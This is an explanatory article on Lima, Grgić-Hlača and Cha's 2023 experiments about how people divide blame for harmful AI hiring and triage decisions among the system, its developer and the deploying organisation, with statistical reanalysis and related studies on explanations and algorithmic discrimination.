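# What shapes people's blame for algorithmic harm: the 2023 experiments of Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha

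## What the study asked and how its three experiments worked

Companies and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort job applications and to decide which patients a doctor should see first. These systems make harmful mistakes, and some have treated women or Black people worse than other people. When that happens, there are at least three candidates for blame: the system itself, the developer who built it, and the organisation that deployed it, which researchers in this field call the user. How ordinary people divide the blame matters because a liability law that clashes with public opinion may be hard to keep in force.

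In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha examined what shapes people's blame for algorithmic harm through three online experiments with 1,153 people in the United States. They presented the work in April 2023 at CHI, an annual conference on human-computer interaction. Participants placed a good deal of blame on developers and users in every story. Whether the system gave a reason for its decision made little difference. A sexist or racist reason raised blame most for the developer, and a patient's death raised it most for the hospital. Blame for the machine varied mainly with whether participants thought a machine could be blamed at all.

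Lima's curriculum vitae (2025) lists two computer science degrees from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). For the second, Lima wrote a thesis on explainability and responsibility under Cha. In September 2023 Lima moved to the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum, Germany, as a doctoral researcher.

### Blame, obligation and accountability

Blame is a response to someone for something bad they have already done. Participants in the experiments made blame judgments by rating, from 0 to 6, how much blame an actor deserved for a decision. An obligation concerns what an actor ought to do in the future, and here it means responsibility for ensuring that a decision is correct. An actor who neglects an obligation is open to blame when things go wrong.

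Accountability for a harm means having to explain it to someone entitled to ask, and perhaps being penalized. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) argue that anyone whose faulty action contributed to a harm is a candidate for being held accountable, so settling who is to blame helps to settle who should be held accountable. But a company officer may be held accountable because of their post, or because the company can afford to pay, even if nobody thinks the officer did anything wrong.

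Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do, so society cannot fairly hold them responsible for it. The gap is the harm for which nobody can then be held responsible. Lima and colleagues also worry that if people blame the machine, the firm behind it may use the machine to shield itself from blame.

Philosophers disagree about what blame is, and the 2023 paper draws on several of their accounts. Peter Strawson (1962) centred his account on emotional responses such as resentment, which he called reactive attitudes. For T. M. Scanlon, to blame a person is to judge that they have damaged your relationship with them and to change your attitude towards them accordingly, as when you stop confiding in a friend who gave away a secret. Shoemaker and Vargas (2019), in *Moral torch fishing*, define blame by its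 function, which is to signal the blamer's commitment to a set of norms, whatever feelings or judgments carry the signal.

All of these accounts face counterexamples. George Sher pointed out that we can blame Nero for the burning of Rome without feeling any resentment, an objection that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014). R. Jay Wallace complained that Scanlon's account leaves out the opprobrium, and so "leaves the blame out of blame". The word "blame" also has a causal sense, as when we say a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour. Philosophers usually set that sense aside, but ordinary speakers use it often.

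Lima and colleagues did not define "blame" for their participants. They wanted lay intuitions, and they reasoned that a definition would bias the answers and measure how well people could follow instructions. That seems a fair choice for a study of public reactions, but they acknowledge that it leaves unclear whether a participant meant the same thing by "blame" for each actor. Someone might blame the machine to signal a commitment to fair treatment and blame the developer to condemn immoral behaviour. A participant who gives the AI system a 4 may also mean only that it produced the bad decision, not that it acted wrongly. So a 4 for the system and a 4 for its developer may not express the same kind or amount of blame. Comparing ratings of one actor across different stories is more reliable, provided that the story does not itself change what people mean by the word.

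### The three experiments

In all three experiments, participants read and judged vignettes, which are short invented stories. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version of a story and then compared the groups.

Study 1, with 209 people, was about hiring. In its story, a local software firm called Systemy uses an AI system to decide whom to hire. The applicant, Taylor, is "a female junior software developer that has just graduated college." A week after applying, she receives a rejection by email. One group of participants read a rejection with no explanation. A second group read the same email with a neutral explanation, that the hiring system had decided this "because you do not have the necessary experience". The third group read a discriminatory explanation: "Our hiring AI system has decided this because you are a woman." The researchers modelled these post-hoc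 explanations, meaning reasons given after the decision, on the one-line reasons that Facebook gives its users for showing them an advertisement, so that any participant could follow them.

No real employer would send that third email, since doing so would mean admitting to breaking US law. Lima and colleagues chose it to make the discrimination unmistakable, and they concede that real hiring systems mostly discriminate indirectly, without using gender as an input. They picked the name "Taylor" because it suits any gender and is common among both White and African American people, to keep gender and race in the background where the story did not need them. But Taylor is described as female in all three versions of the vignette, so even participants who read no explanation knew that a software firm's algorithm had rejected a woman, and some may have suspected sexism without prompting.

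After the story, participants answered the same three questions about the AI system, its developer and Systemy, in random order:

- How much blame does this actor deserve for the decision? (0 = no blame at all, 6 = extreme blame)
- How responsible was this actor for ensuring that the decision was correct? (0 = not responsible at all, 6 = extremely responsible)
- Why? (one or two sentences in the participant's own words)

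They then rated the decision itself, again from 0 to 6, on how harmful and fair it was, how far the system had explained it, and a few other qualities such as moral wrongness and intention. Some of these ratings served as manipulation checks, which test whether a change in the story altered the perception it was meant to alter. The comparison depended on people who read the sexist email finding the decision less fair, and they did, by a wide margin.

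Participants in Study 1 rated the harm at only 3.86 on average, close to the middle of the scale, perhaps because being turned down for a job seems more like a missed chance than an injury. The design also could not separate harm from unfairness, because people who thought the decision less fair tended to think it more harmful.

Study 2, with 406 people, used an emergency room scenario so that the explanation and the outcome could vary separately. Taylor, a woman, goes to a hospital called West Medical after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm, common signs of a heart attack. An AI system ranks her as a non-critical patient, so she has to wait. The system gives no reason, cites her lack of pre-existing conditions, or cites the fact that she is a woman. In one ending, a doctor examines her after eight hours and prescribes medication. In the other, she has a heart attack and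 dies without proper care. Combining the three explanation conditions with the two endings makes six versions. The scenario is based on fact, since doctors underdiagnose and undertreat coronary heart disease in women.

Study 3, with 538 people, kept the hospital setting but varied the patient. Taylor was now either a woman or an African American person, with symptoms of either a heart attack or kidney failure, and the discriminatory explanation named gender or race to match. Including race made the story more realistic, because doctors have used it as a variable in decisions about kidney disease. Half of the conditions also included a passage saying that the system had learned from past decisions "without explicit rules set by those involved in its development". The passage was meant to raise perceived autonomy, which is how far people think a system decides for itself rather than as its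 developer programmed it. It barely did, and the researchers dropped it from their main analysis.

The variations in Study 3 combined to make 48 different texts, each read by about eleven people. Its results therefore come from comparing pooled groups, such as everyone who read that Taylor died with everyone who read that Taylor lived. No human recruiter or nurse made the decision in any of the three studies, so the experiments cannot show whether people blame a machine less than they would blame a person for the same act.

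### Who took part, and what the numbers can detect

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants lived in the United States and had completed at least 50 earlier tasks, with an approval rate of at least 95%. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers excluded 19 people who failed attention checks. The average age was about 35, and a little under half were women. The sample was not representative of Americans. Participants in an earlier Prolific study by the same three researchers were younger, better educated and far more liberal than the country as a whole, and the participants here were probably similar.

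To read the results one needs two measures of effect size, that is, of how large a difference is. The first, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two group means by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their mean:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

In Study 1, for example, blame for the AI system averaged 3.25 among people who read no explanation and 2.68 among those who read the neutral one, with a standard deviation of 2.17 in both groups. Dividing the 0.57-point difference by 2.17 gives a d of 0.26, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. When the two standard deviations differ, researchers use a pooled value. They conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that these labels are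 arbitrary and that a small effect can matter a great deal.

The second measure, partial eta squared, is the share of variation in the answers associated with one factor, after setting other factors aside. It equals the variation tied to that factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. For the fairness ratings in Study 1, this is 241 / (241 + 495), or 0.33. About a third of the variation in how fair people found the decision was associated with which email they had read, which is a very strong effect for an experiment of this kind. Most of the effects on blame are far smaller; Lima and colleagues call 0.02 small and 0.06 medium.

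The researchers calculated that 67 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (d = 0.5), and Study 1 had between 68 and 72 per group. For ratings of the AI system, half a standard deviation was more than a full point on the scale. A real difference of d = 0.26, like the one in the example, would have had only about a one-in-three chance of reaching statistical significance. Studies 2 and 3 had at least 135 people per explanation, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation. Where the paper reports no effect based on Study 1 alone, the study could have missed a real effect of up to about a point.

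### Where blame and obligation part

The mean obligation ratings were as follows, on the scale from 0 to 6.

| | AI system | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (hiring) | 2.66 | 4.10 | 4.03 |
| Study 2 (emergency room) | 3.26 | 4.40 | 4.71 |
| Study 3 (emergency room) | 3.27 | 4.33 | 4.93 |

Participants blame the AI system least every time, by more than a point. They blame the developer and the user almost equally in the hiring story, and the user most in the hospital stories.

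This ranking alone does not show that participants distinguished obligation from blame, because the AI system also received the least blame. In Study 1 its blame ratings averaged about 3.0, compared with 4.2 for the developer and 4.3 for the firm. But changing the story affected the two judgments differently. Blame for the developer and the user rose when the email gave a sexist reason, while obligation did not change for any of the three actors. Participants who thought the rejection more harmful blamed all three more but did not assign any of them more obligation. In Studies 2 and 3, the story changed obligation ratings only slightly, if at all. That pattern makes sense if participants took the question to be about whose job it was to get the decision right, which does not depend on how the decision turned out. It also somewhat eases the concern that participants took "How responsible was"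 the actor as a second question about fault, which they could easily have done because it is in the past tense.

The earlier Prolific study, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021), compared AI programs with human decision-makers, which the 2023 experiments did not. Its two experiments, with about 200 people each, concerned bail, the release of a defendant before trial. They used real cases from Broward County, Florida, where courts had used a risk-scoring program called COMPAS. Each participant assessed eight cases, four with an AI program and four with a human judge. The program or judge advised the court in one experiment and made the bail decision in the other. Participants then rated, from −3 to 3, how far they agreed with statements about eight kinds of responsibility, such as that the program or judge should be blamed for the outcome, or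 should ensure that the defendant's rights were protected.

In 2021, participants blamed humans and machines about equally, with statistically insignificant differences of 0.03 points for decision-makers and 0.11 for advisers. They assigned more obligation to humans, by 0.21 points for decision-makers and 0.28 for advisers. These gaps are reliable but small, while those in 2023 were a point or more. However, the 2021 comparison was between a machine and a human in the same role, whereas the 2023 comparison was between a machine and the developer or hospital responsible for it, which has duties of its own. The larger gaps in 2023 may therefore reflect what people expect of those who build and run a system, more than any general view that machines have few obligations.

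## Whether an explanation changes who is blamed

Many AI systems are black boxes. Even their developers can't say how the system got from a job application or a list of symptoms to a decision. Researchers in explainable AI try to fix this by building models simple enough for a person to follow, or by adding post-hoc explanations to models that nobody can follow. Lima and colleagues cite a global review of AI ethics guidelines in which explainability was the most prominent principle. Supporters argue, among other things, that explanations keep humans answerable for what machines do. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argued that post-hoc explanations might instead draw blame onto the machine.

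### Two arguments about explanations

The argument that explanations secure human accountability has four steps:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for a machine's decision only if they have meaningful control over it.
2. To have that control, they must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have.
3. An explanation gives them this understanding.
4. Explanations therefore let us trace responsibility for the decision back to people.

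Joshua Brand, an AI ethics researcher at Télécom Paris, defends a version of this in which having an explanation lets a person justify a course of action, and so take responsibility for it. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* applies similar reasoning to weapons, where a user who cannot understand a system cannot easily predict or answer for what it does.

In 2022 Lima and colleagues attributed the argument to the philosopher Scott Robbins, but in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) he calls principles requiring explicable AI "misguided". Such a requirement assumes we already have a list of acceptable considerations for the decision, and Robbins argues that having the list would rule out using machine learning at all.

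Step 3 is also weak because the person who reads an explanation is often not the person who built or runs the system. Taylor learns from the email why the firm rejected her, but the developer learns nothing from it.

The 2022 argument starts from T. M. Scanlon's account of blame and runs like this:

1. To blame an agent is to respond to the reasons on which it acted.
2. A post-hoc explanation looks like a statement of the machine's reasons.
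3. A machine that seems to have reasons seems to act intentionally, and a machine that can explain itself also seems capable.
4. People assign more blame to agents they see as intentional, or as capable of preventing the harm.
5. People will therefore blame an explained machine more, and the developer's part in the decision will be harder to see.

Lima and colleagues conclude only that explained systems "may" attract more blame. The fourth step of the argument has the best support. For example, *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) reports experiments on how perceiving a mind in an AI increases the blame people give it. The third step is weaker. Its evidence for capability is that people follow the advice of explained systems too readily, partly because they trust the explanations too much. But trusting a system's advice is different from thinking it should have known better.

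Judgments of responsibility do not always match perceived intention. In the experiments reported in *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, participants who read stories describing a robot's actions in mental terms held the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, yet rated its actions as equally intentional in both cases.

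According to the 2022 paper, some explanations may also make a bad outcome look like the fault of the person the system made a decision about, such as a job applicant or a patient. These are counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way, and so seem to put that person in control. That control can be illusory, since telling someone they lacked the collateral for a loan doesn't give them a way to get collateral.

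These arguments lead to opposite predictions about the ratings. The accountability argument concerns whom we can fairly hold responsible, which may differ from whom people actually blame, so it needs an extra assumption to predict blame. In setting out the test, Lima and colleagues suppose that explanations also make the human role more visible to the public. If so, participants who read a neutral explanation should blame the developer and user more and the machine less. If the 2022 argument is right, they should blame the machine more and the developer, if anything, less.

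### What the neutral explanations did

Participants noticed the neutral explanations. Those who read one rated the extent to which the system had explained its decision between 1.5 and 2.1 points higher than those who read none. The two groups' blame ratings differed far less. The table shows the mean blame rating with a neutral explanation minus the mean with none, on the scale from 0 to 6.

| | AI system | Developer | User |
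|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (hiring) | −0.57 | +0.27 | −0.02 |
| Study 2 (emergency room) | −0.58 | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Study 3 (emergency room) | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.04 |

None of these nine differences was statistically significant. The closest was the drop in blame for the AI system in Study 2, which had a p-value of 0.06 after a correction for comparing three groups with one another, and about 0.02 without it. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect; researchers usually require less than 0.05.) The 2022 argument would lead us to expect blame for the AI system to rise instead.

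Pooling the three studies gives a more precise estimate. Lima and colleagues did this and show the results in a chart. The figures here are a separate recalculation from the means, standard deviations and group sizes that they published. For the AI system, Cohen's d comes to −0.26, −0.28 and +0.07 in Studies 1, 2 and 3. A fixed-effect average assumes that all three studies measure the same true effect, and weights each one by 1 divided by the variance of its d, so that larger studies count for more. With n₁ and n₂ people in the two groups, the variance is approximately:

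variance of d = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁ × n₂) + d² / (2 × (n₁ + n₂))

This gives the studies weights of about 34, 67 and 92, which add up to 193. Then:

average d = (34 × −0.26 + 67 × −0.28 + 92 × 0.07) / 193 = −0.11

The standard error is 1/√193, or 0.07, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.03. The same calculation gives an average of 0.00 for the developer (−0.14 to 0.14) and −0.03 for the user (−0.17 to 0.11).

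This null result limits how large the average effect of explanations could plausibly be, but it does not show that they have no effect. For the AI system, the interval runs from a fall of about half a point on the blame scale to a rise of less than a tenth of a point. The data are therefore consistent with a modest drop in blame for the AI system but with almost no increase, which counts against the 2022 argument more strongly than the phrase "no effect" suggests. For the developer, the data are consistent with a change of about a quarter of a point in either direction. If explanations do direct blame towards developers, the average effect in stories like these is small.

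All of this assumes that the studies share one true effect, but their results do not agree very well. By a standard measure, about 64% of the variation between the three estimates for the AI system reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, although three studies are too few to estimate that share well. A random-effects average, which allows the true effect to differ between studies, is −0.14, with a wider interval of −0.38 to 0.10. By this estimate, a rise of about a fifth of a point is still possible.

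Studies 2 and 3 used the same hospital and the same neutral sentence, yet blame for the machine fell in one and rose slightly in the other. It is hard to say why. Study 3 added a second illness, African American patients and the passage about how the system had learned, and any of these might matter. The difference might also be due to chance.

### What a one-sentence reason can test

The comparison was meant to isolate the effect of giving an explanation, but every explanation also has content. Participants who read that Taylor lacked experience learned both that the system had given a reason and that the reason was fairly ordinary. Giving a reason might make the machine seem more blameworthy, while an acceptable reason might make the decision seem less blameworthy, and the two effects could cancel out.

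In Study 1, the neutral explanation raised ratings of the decision's fairness by 0.60 points (p = 0.06), which is weak evidence for this. Perceived fairness doesn't explain much in Study 2, where it rose by only 0.19 points but blame for the machine fell by as much as in Study 1. The hospital's reason is also not obviously a good one. Some readers may think it careless for a system to rank a patient with heart attack symptoms as non-critical because she has no pre-existing conditions, while others may think it sensible. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test several reasons of varying quality, including reasons that participants had already rated for acceptability.

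In Study 1, only the rejection email with an explanation mentions the AI system, beginning its reason with "Our hiring AI system has decided this". All participants had already read that the firm was using AI to decide whom to hire, but this wording reminded the explanation group. The reminder should have made it easier to blame the AI system, yet blame towards it fell, if it changed at all.

The experiments also tested the conclusion of the 2022 argument, but they do not show which step fails. Participants rated how intentional the system's decision was and whether it could have decided differently. These ratings are close to the intentionality and capability in step 3, but Lima and colleagues report no results for either question. If a neutral explanation did not make the system seem more intentional, the argument fails at step 3. If it did, and blame still did not rise, a later step fails.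 The researchers have released their data, so others could check.

Three questions in Study 3 about how far the developer had controlled or programmed the decision come closest to testing the accountability argument. The neutral explanation changed the average answer by 0.32 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). So there is little sign that participants took the explanation as evidence about the developer's control.

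The study did not test the claim that explanations can shift blame onto the recipient, because participants did not rate Taylor's own responsibility. The hiring explanation would have suited such a test. "You do not have the necessary experience" attributes the rejection to Taylor, and some participants may well have concluded that she should have applied for a different job. The study also used no counterfactual explanations, the kind that Lima and colleagues most worried would shift blame this way. All its explanations were single sentences of plain text, and the researchers say that other ways of explaining a decision need their own tests.

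### Experiments with other kinds of explanation

Other researchers have tested explanations given through pictures, charts and talking machines, with mixed results. Lima and colleagues summarise an early robot experiment by Kim and Hinds (2006), in which people blamed the users less when the robot explained its mistake. This finding conflicts with the hope that explanations keep responsibility with humans.

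Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, asked 410 people to sort photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous with the help of an AI app. About half of them also saw visual explanations, which highlighted the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the app's answer and showed similar pictures from its training data. Everyone then imagined that they had trusted the app and given a friend a poisonous mushroom. People who had seen the explanations blamed the AI less, with an average rating of 3.72 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.15 for those who had not (d = 0.25). One possible reason is that an explanation gives people a chance to spot the error, which makes it harder to shift the blame onto the app. If so, they should also have blamed themselves more, but the difference in self-blame was not significant.

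The drop did not replicate in a second experiment with 501 people, in which Leichtmann and colleagues tested three types of visual explanation separately. None of them reliably changed blame for the AI, though the average in all three groups was 0.10 to 0.19 points lower than without explanations. This fits the pooled estimate from the 2023 stories quite well. If explanations affect blame for the machine at all, they seem to reduce it a little. The agreement is only suggestive, because participants in the mushroom experiments were judging an app they had just used and a harm they had imagined causing themselves.

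The best recent evidence for the opposite view is *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 200 people judged whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. Some participants also saw which features of the car had influenced each piece of advice. These explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent assigned it much more responsibility for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency shifts responsibility towards the AI.

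That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent each person found the system. Someone who is generally impressed by AI might rate it as both clearer and more responsible. The correlation between receiving explanations and assigning responsibility to the AI was only 0.10, which is not statistically significant with 200 people. Its direction is consistent with the 2022 argument, and it is equivalent to a d of about 0.2. But participants never learned how well they had done, and nobody was harmed, so "responsibility" here may mean little more than having contributed to the answer.

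Other recent studies bear on the question less directly. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) varies whether mock jurors can assign fault to the AI, not whether the AI explains itself. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies by chatbots, many participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when discussing responsibility for an error. An explanation could shift blame among these three without changing the total, and a single rating for "the AI system" might miss part of that shift.

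### What developers choose to reveal

Lima and colleagues present their null result mainly as a challenge to advocates of explainable AI, but it counts at least as heavily against their own earlier argument. They accept that the law may need explanations to hold people responsible, whatever the public feels. Their experiments are evidence against the idea that an explanation by itself changes whom the public blames. They also find this somewhat reassuring, because a developer who wants to escape blame would have to do so more deliberately than by simply providing an explanation.

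Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha also worry that developers could use explanations to hide discrimination, because developers decide what an explanation reveals. A developer whose system discriminates could have it cite a lack of experience instead. People blame developers more when the discrimination is in plain view, which gives developers a reason to hide it. However, participants blamed the developer about as much when the system gave a bland reason as when it gave none, which suggests that a bland reason protects the developer no better than silence. A false reason becomes useful when the law requires an explanation. No participant in the three studies learned that the stated reason was a cover for another one, so the studies cannot show how much people would blame a developer who was found out.

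## How unfairness and harm change blame

A neutral explanation left blame roughly unchanged, but a sexist or racist explanation raised it, and so did the patient's death. The biased explanations concern unfairness, while the death concerns harm. A decision is unfair when it rests on the wrong grounds, such as an applicant's gender, and harmful when it leaves someone worse off, whatever the grounds. A hospital that makes a woman wait because she is a woman treats her unfairly even if she recovers. If she dies after an honest misjudgement, she has been terribly harmed but may not have been treated unfairly.

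### How far the experiments separated the two

In Studies 2 and 3, Lima and colleagues paired every explanation with both endings, so unfairness and harm varied separately in the stories, but readers did not entirely separate the two. People who read a discriminatory explanation also found the decision more harmful, and people who read that Taylor died also found it less fair. The table shows how many points each change added to the two ratings.

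| | Perceived unfairness | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory explanation, Study 2 | +1.66 | +1.10 |
| Discriminatory explanation, Study 3 | +1.67 | +0.80 |
| Patient's death, Study 2 | about +0.9 | about +2.2 |
| Patient's death, Study 3 | about +1.1 | about +2.2 |

The first two rows compare a discriminatory explanation with none. The last two are estimates worked out from the published variance tables, because the researchers gave the averages for the two endings only in a chart.

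Both reactions can be defended, since discrimination is arguably an injury in itself and an avoidable death can make the process behind it look worse. But they mean that a rise in blame after a discriminatory explanation could partly be a response to harm, and a rise after a death could partly be a response to unfairness.

### Blame for discrimination

In the hiring story, average blame for the developer was 3.51 among people who read no explanation and 5.25 among those who read that the system had rejected Taylor for being a woman. For the firm, the averages were 3.91 and 5.07. Average blame for the AI system was about the same in both groups, at 3.25 and 3.18.

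For all three studies, the next table shows average blame with a discriminatory explanation minus average blame in each of the other two groups.

| | AI system | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, compared with no explanation | −0.07 | +1.74 | +1.16 |
| Study 1, compared with a neutral one | +0.50 | +1.47 | +1.17 |
| Study 2, compared with no explanation | +0.10 | +0.70 | +0.32 |
| Study 2, compared with a neutral one | +0.67 | +1.01 | +0.52 |
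| Study 3, compared with no explanation | +0.13 | +1.00 | +0.28 |
| Study 3, compared with a neutral one | −0.01 | +0.86 | +0.24 |

The result for the developer is solid. All six differences are statistically significant, and the pooled Cohen's d is about 0.6 against either comparison group. The result for the user is weaker. Discrimination clearly raised blame for the hiring firm, but for the hospital only one of the four differences was significant (0.52 points, in Study 2). One possible reason is that blame for the hospital already averaged about 4.7 out of 6 when no explanation was given, which left less room for it to rise. This can't fully explain the result, because the patient's death still raised blame for the hospital considerably.

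The effect of a discriminatory explanation on blame for the AI system depends on the comparison. In Study 2, people blamed the system 0.67 points more when it gave a discriminatory explanation than when it gave a neutral one (p = 0.02). Lima and colleagues treat this difference as marginal and conclude from their pooled analysis that perceived fairness did not affect blame for the system. Their conclusion fits the comparison with no explanation, for which a recalculation from their published averages gives a pooled d of 0.04 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.18). The same method gives a pooled d of 0.15 for the comparison with the neutral explanation (95% interval from just above zero to 0.29).

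The neutral explanation is arguably the better comparison for measuring the effect of unfairness, because both groups then read that the system gave a reason and only the content of that reason varies. But the difference disappeared in Study 3, the largest of the three experiments. Overall, unfair grounds appear to add between zero and about half a point to blame for the machine, and about a point to blame for the developer.

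Study 3 partly answered the objection that no real system would announce an illegal reason, because the researchers describe race as a factor that a hospital could lawfully use. Participants found the racial explanation about as unfair as the gender explanation. Lima and colleagues say their finding about the machine holds for both, but they do not publish separate blame ratings for race and gender, so readers cannot check this from the tables. The example is also less realistic than it sounds, because using race as one variable in decisions about kidney disease is very different from ranking a patient as non-critical simply "because the patient is African American". Half of the stories about a Black patient also involved symptoms of a heart attack, where the kidney precedent doesn't apply.

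### Blame for a death

The patient's death raised average blame for everyone.

| | AI system | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | +0.60 | +0.47 | +0.76 |
| Study 3 | +0.80 | +0.45 | +0.82 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which says that fairness and harmfulness raised blame for developers and users but had "little to no effect" on judgments of AI systems. In both studies, the death added more points to blame for the machine than to blame for the developer. The paper's effect sizes also show that the death affected blame for the machine at least as much as blame for the developer. Partial eta squared in the two studies was 0.02 and 0.04 for the machine, 0.02 and 0.03 for the developer, and 0.07 and 0.08 for the hospital.

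In Study 3, blame rose almost as much for the machine (0.80 points) as for the hospital (0.82). But the effect size for the hospital is twice as large because participants' ratings of it varied less, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 compared with 2.1 for the machine. The same increase produces a larger effect size when ratings vary less.

Lima and colleagues also support the abstract's claim by pointing out that the death no longer had a significant effect on blame for the machine once they took account of the reasons participants gave for their ratings. But the figure they rely on, 0.30 points, applies only to people who read no explanation. Averaged over all three explanation groups, the effect in the same model is about 0.46 points for the machine and 0.37 for the developer. So the abstract is roughly right about unfairness and wrong about harm. In the body of the paper, they are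 more careful and describe the effect of harm on blame for the machine as small.

The contrast between developers and users holds up better. A rough calculation can test whether it survives the overlap between perceived unfairness and perceived harm. Suppose that each extra point of perceived unfairness adds u points of blame and each extra point of perceived harm adds h. For the developer in Study 2, the discriminatory explanation and the death then give one equation each:

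0.70 = 1.66u + 1.10h

0.47 = 0.93u + 2.20h

For the developer, the solution is u = 0.39 and h = 0.05. In Study 3 the values are 0.66 and −0.14. For the hospital, u is close to zero in both studies and h is just under 0.4. These estimates link the developer's blame to unfairness and the hospital's blame to harm more sharply than the raw differences do. They are imprecise, and the calculation assumes that the stories affected blame only through these two perceptions, but it gives no sign that the overlap created the pattern.

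It also helps explain why perceived harm in Study 1 correlated more strongly with blame for the developer (r = 0.49) than with blame for the firm (0.35) or the machine (0.20), which seems to be the opposite of the hospital result. Study 1 could not separate harm from unfairness, so the correlation with the developer may well have reflected unfairness.

### Does control explain the pattern?

Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each actor for what that actor controls. Developers decide which explanations a system gives and presumably have a large say in the grounds for its decisions. Users decide whether to deploy the system and how much damage its mistakes can do. On this view, people blame the developer when a system decides on bad grounds and the user when its decisions have bad outcomes. The researchers add that design choices could therefore shift blame, citing earlier work on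 self-driving cars in which people held the car's user more responsible when the car was only partly autonomous and blamed developers more when it drove itself entirely.

The experiments did not properly test this idea, though it is plausible. Study 3 varied the developer's control by stating in some stories that the system had learned without explicit rules from its developers, but this barely changed how much control participants thought the developer had. The experiments never varied the hospital's control or asked participants about it. The answers about the developer's control do count against one version of the idea, that the discriminatory explanation raised blame by making the developer seem more in control. Participants who read that explanation blamed the developer 0.86 points more than those who read the neutral one, but the two groups' ratings of the developer's control differed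 by only 0.15 points (p = 0.65).

Control could still matter in another way. People may already assume that the developer controls the grounds, but hold this against the developer only when the grounds are bad. If so, discrimination should raise blame most among participants who attribute the most control to the developer. Researchers could test this with the released data.

Participants may also have blamed the hospital simply for leaving a sick woman in a waiting room. Taylor waits eight hours in an emergency room and dies "without receiving proper medical care", and a hospital has a duty of care to its patients whether or not it uses an AI system. A story in which staff had no chance to intervene would help to separate blame for failing to care for her from blame for deploying the system.

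A later experiment with 716 people in the United States comes closest to testing the control idea. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) described a hiring algorithm that gave Black applicants lower scores than White applicants with similar qualifications. Half of the participants first read about the history of racial discrimination in American hiring. The researchers also varied what they told participants about how the algorithm worked. One group read nothing about this, another read that the algorithm had learned from the company's past decisions, and a third also read that it would repeat any bias in those decisions.

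Among people who had not read the history, learning where the scores came from lowered blame for the developers from 5.70 to 5.00, on a scale from 1 to 7, and raised blame for the company from 4.85 to 5.33, so the company was now blamed more than the developers. Blame for the algorithm fell by about as much as the company's rose, but the drop was not significant. This pattern is what one would expect if people blame whoever supplied the bad grounds, and it suggests that the developer's large share of blame in 2023 depended on participants not knowing where the sexism came from. The passage about learning in Study 3 had no such effect, perhaps because it mentioned past decisions without saying that the hospital had made them. But supplying the data is not quite the same as controlling the system, and participants in the 2025 experiment were not asked about control either.

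Its main result was that the history moved racial groups' perceptions of fairness in opposite directions, though neither the history nor the information about learning changed the overall averages. On a scale from −3 to 3, White participants' average fairness rating of the outcomes fell from −1.32 to −1.59, while the average among all other participants rose from −1.56 to −1.17. Lima and colleagues suggest that a reminder of human prejudice may make even a discriminatory algorithm look objective by comparison. If so, the effect of unfairness on blame may depend on who is judging and what alternative they have in mind. The 2023 paper says participants' own gender and race may matter, but reports no results on this.

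### Do people underreact to algorithmic discrimination?

The machine's sexism barely affected how much people blamed it, so Lima and colleagues suggest that people may underreact to algorithmic discrimination. They draw on a theory that people signal their commitment to shared norms through blame, and worry that those who do not blame a discriminatory machine fail to stand up for fairness and could help normalise harmful stereotypes.

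The natural way to judge whether people underreact to algorithmic discrimination is to compare their reaction with how they react when a human discriminates. The 2023 experiments had no human decision-maker. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues made that comparison in eight studies with more than 3,900 participants, published in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022). In one study, 770 people read about a technology company that hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human resources specialist had rated female applicants lower in the first round. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage at the discrimination averaged 61.10 for the algorithm and 73.40 for the human (d = 0.42).

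Participants also rated the algorithm as less motivated by prejudice than the human (59.36 against 74.67), and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. In a further study, Bigman and colleagues varied the description of the programmers. Participants were more outraged when the algorithm came from a firm with a reputation for sexism than when it came from one known for treating women well, and the first firm's algorithm caused about as much outrage as a human who discriminated. However, when the researchers described an algorithm in more human terms, participants saw more prejudice in it but were no more outraged, which weakens the case that perceived prejudice explains the outrage.

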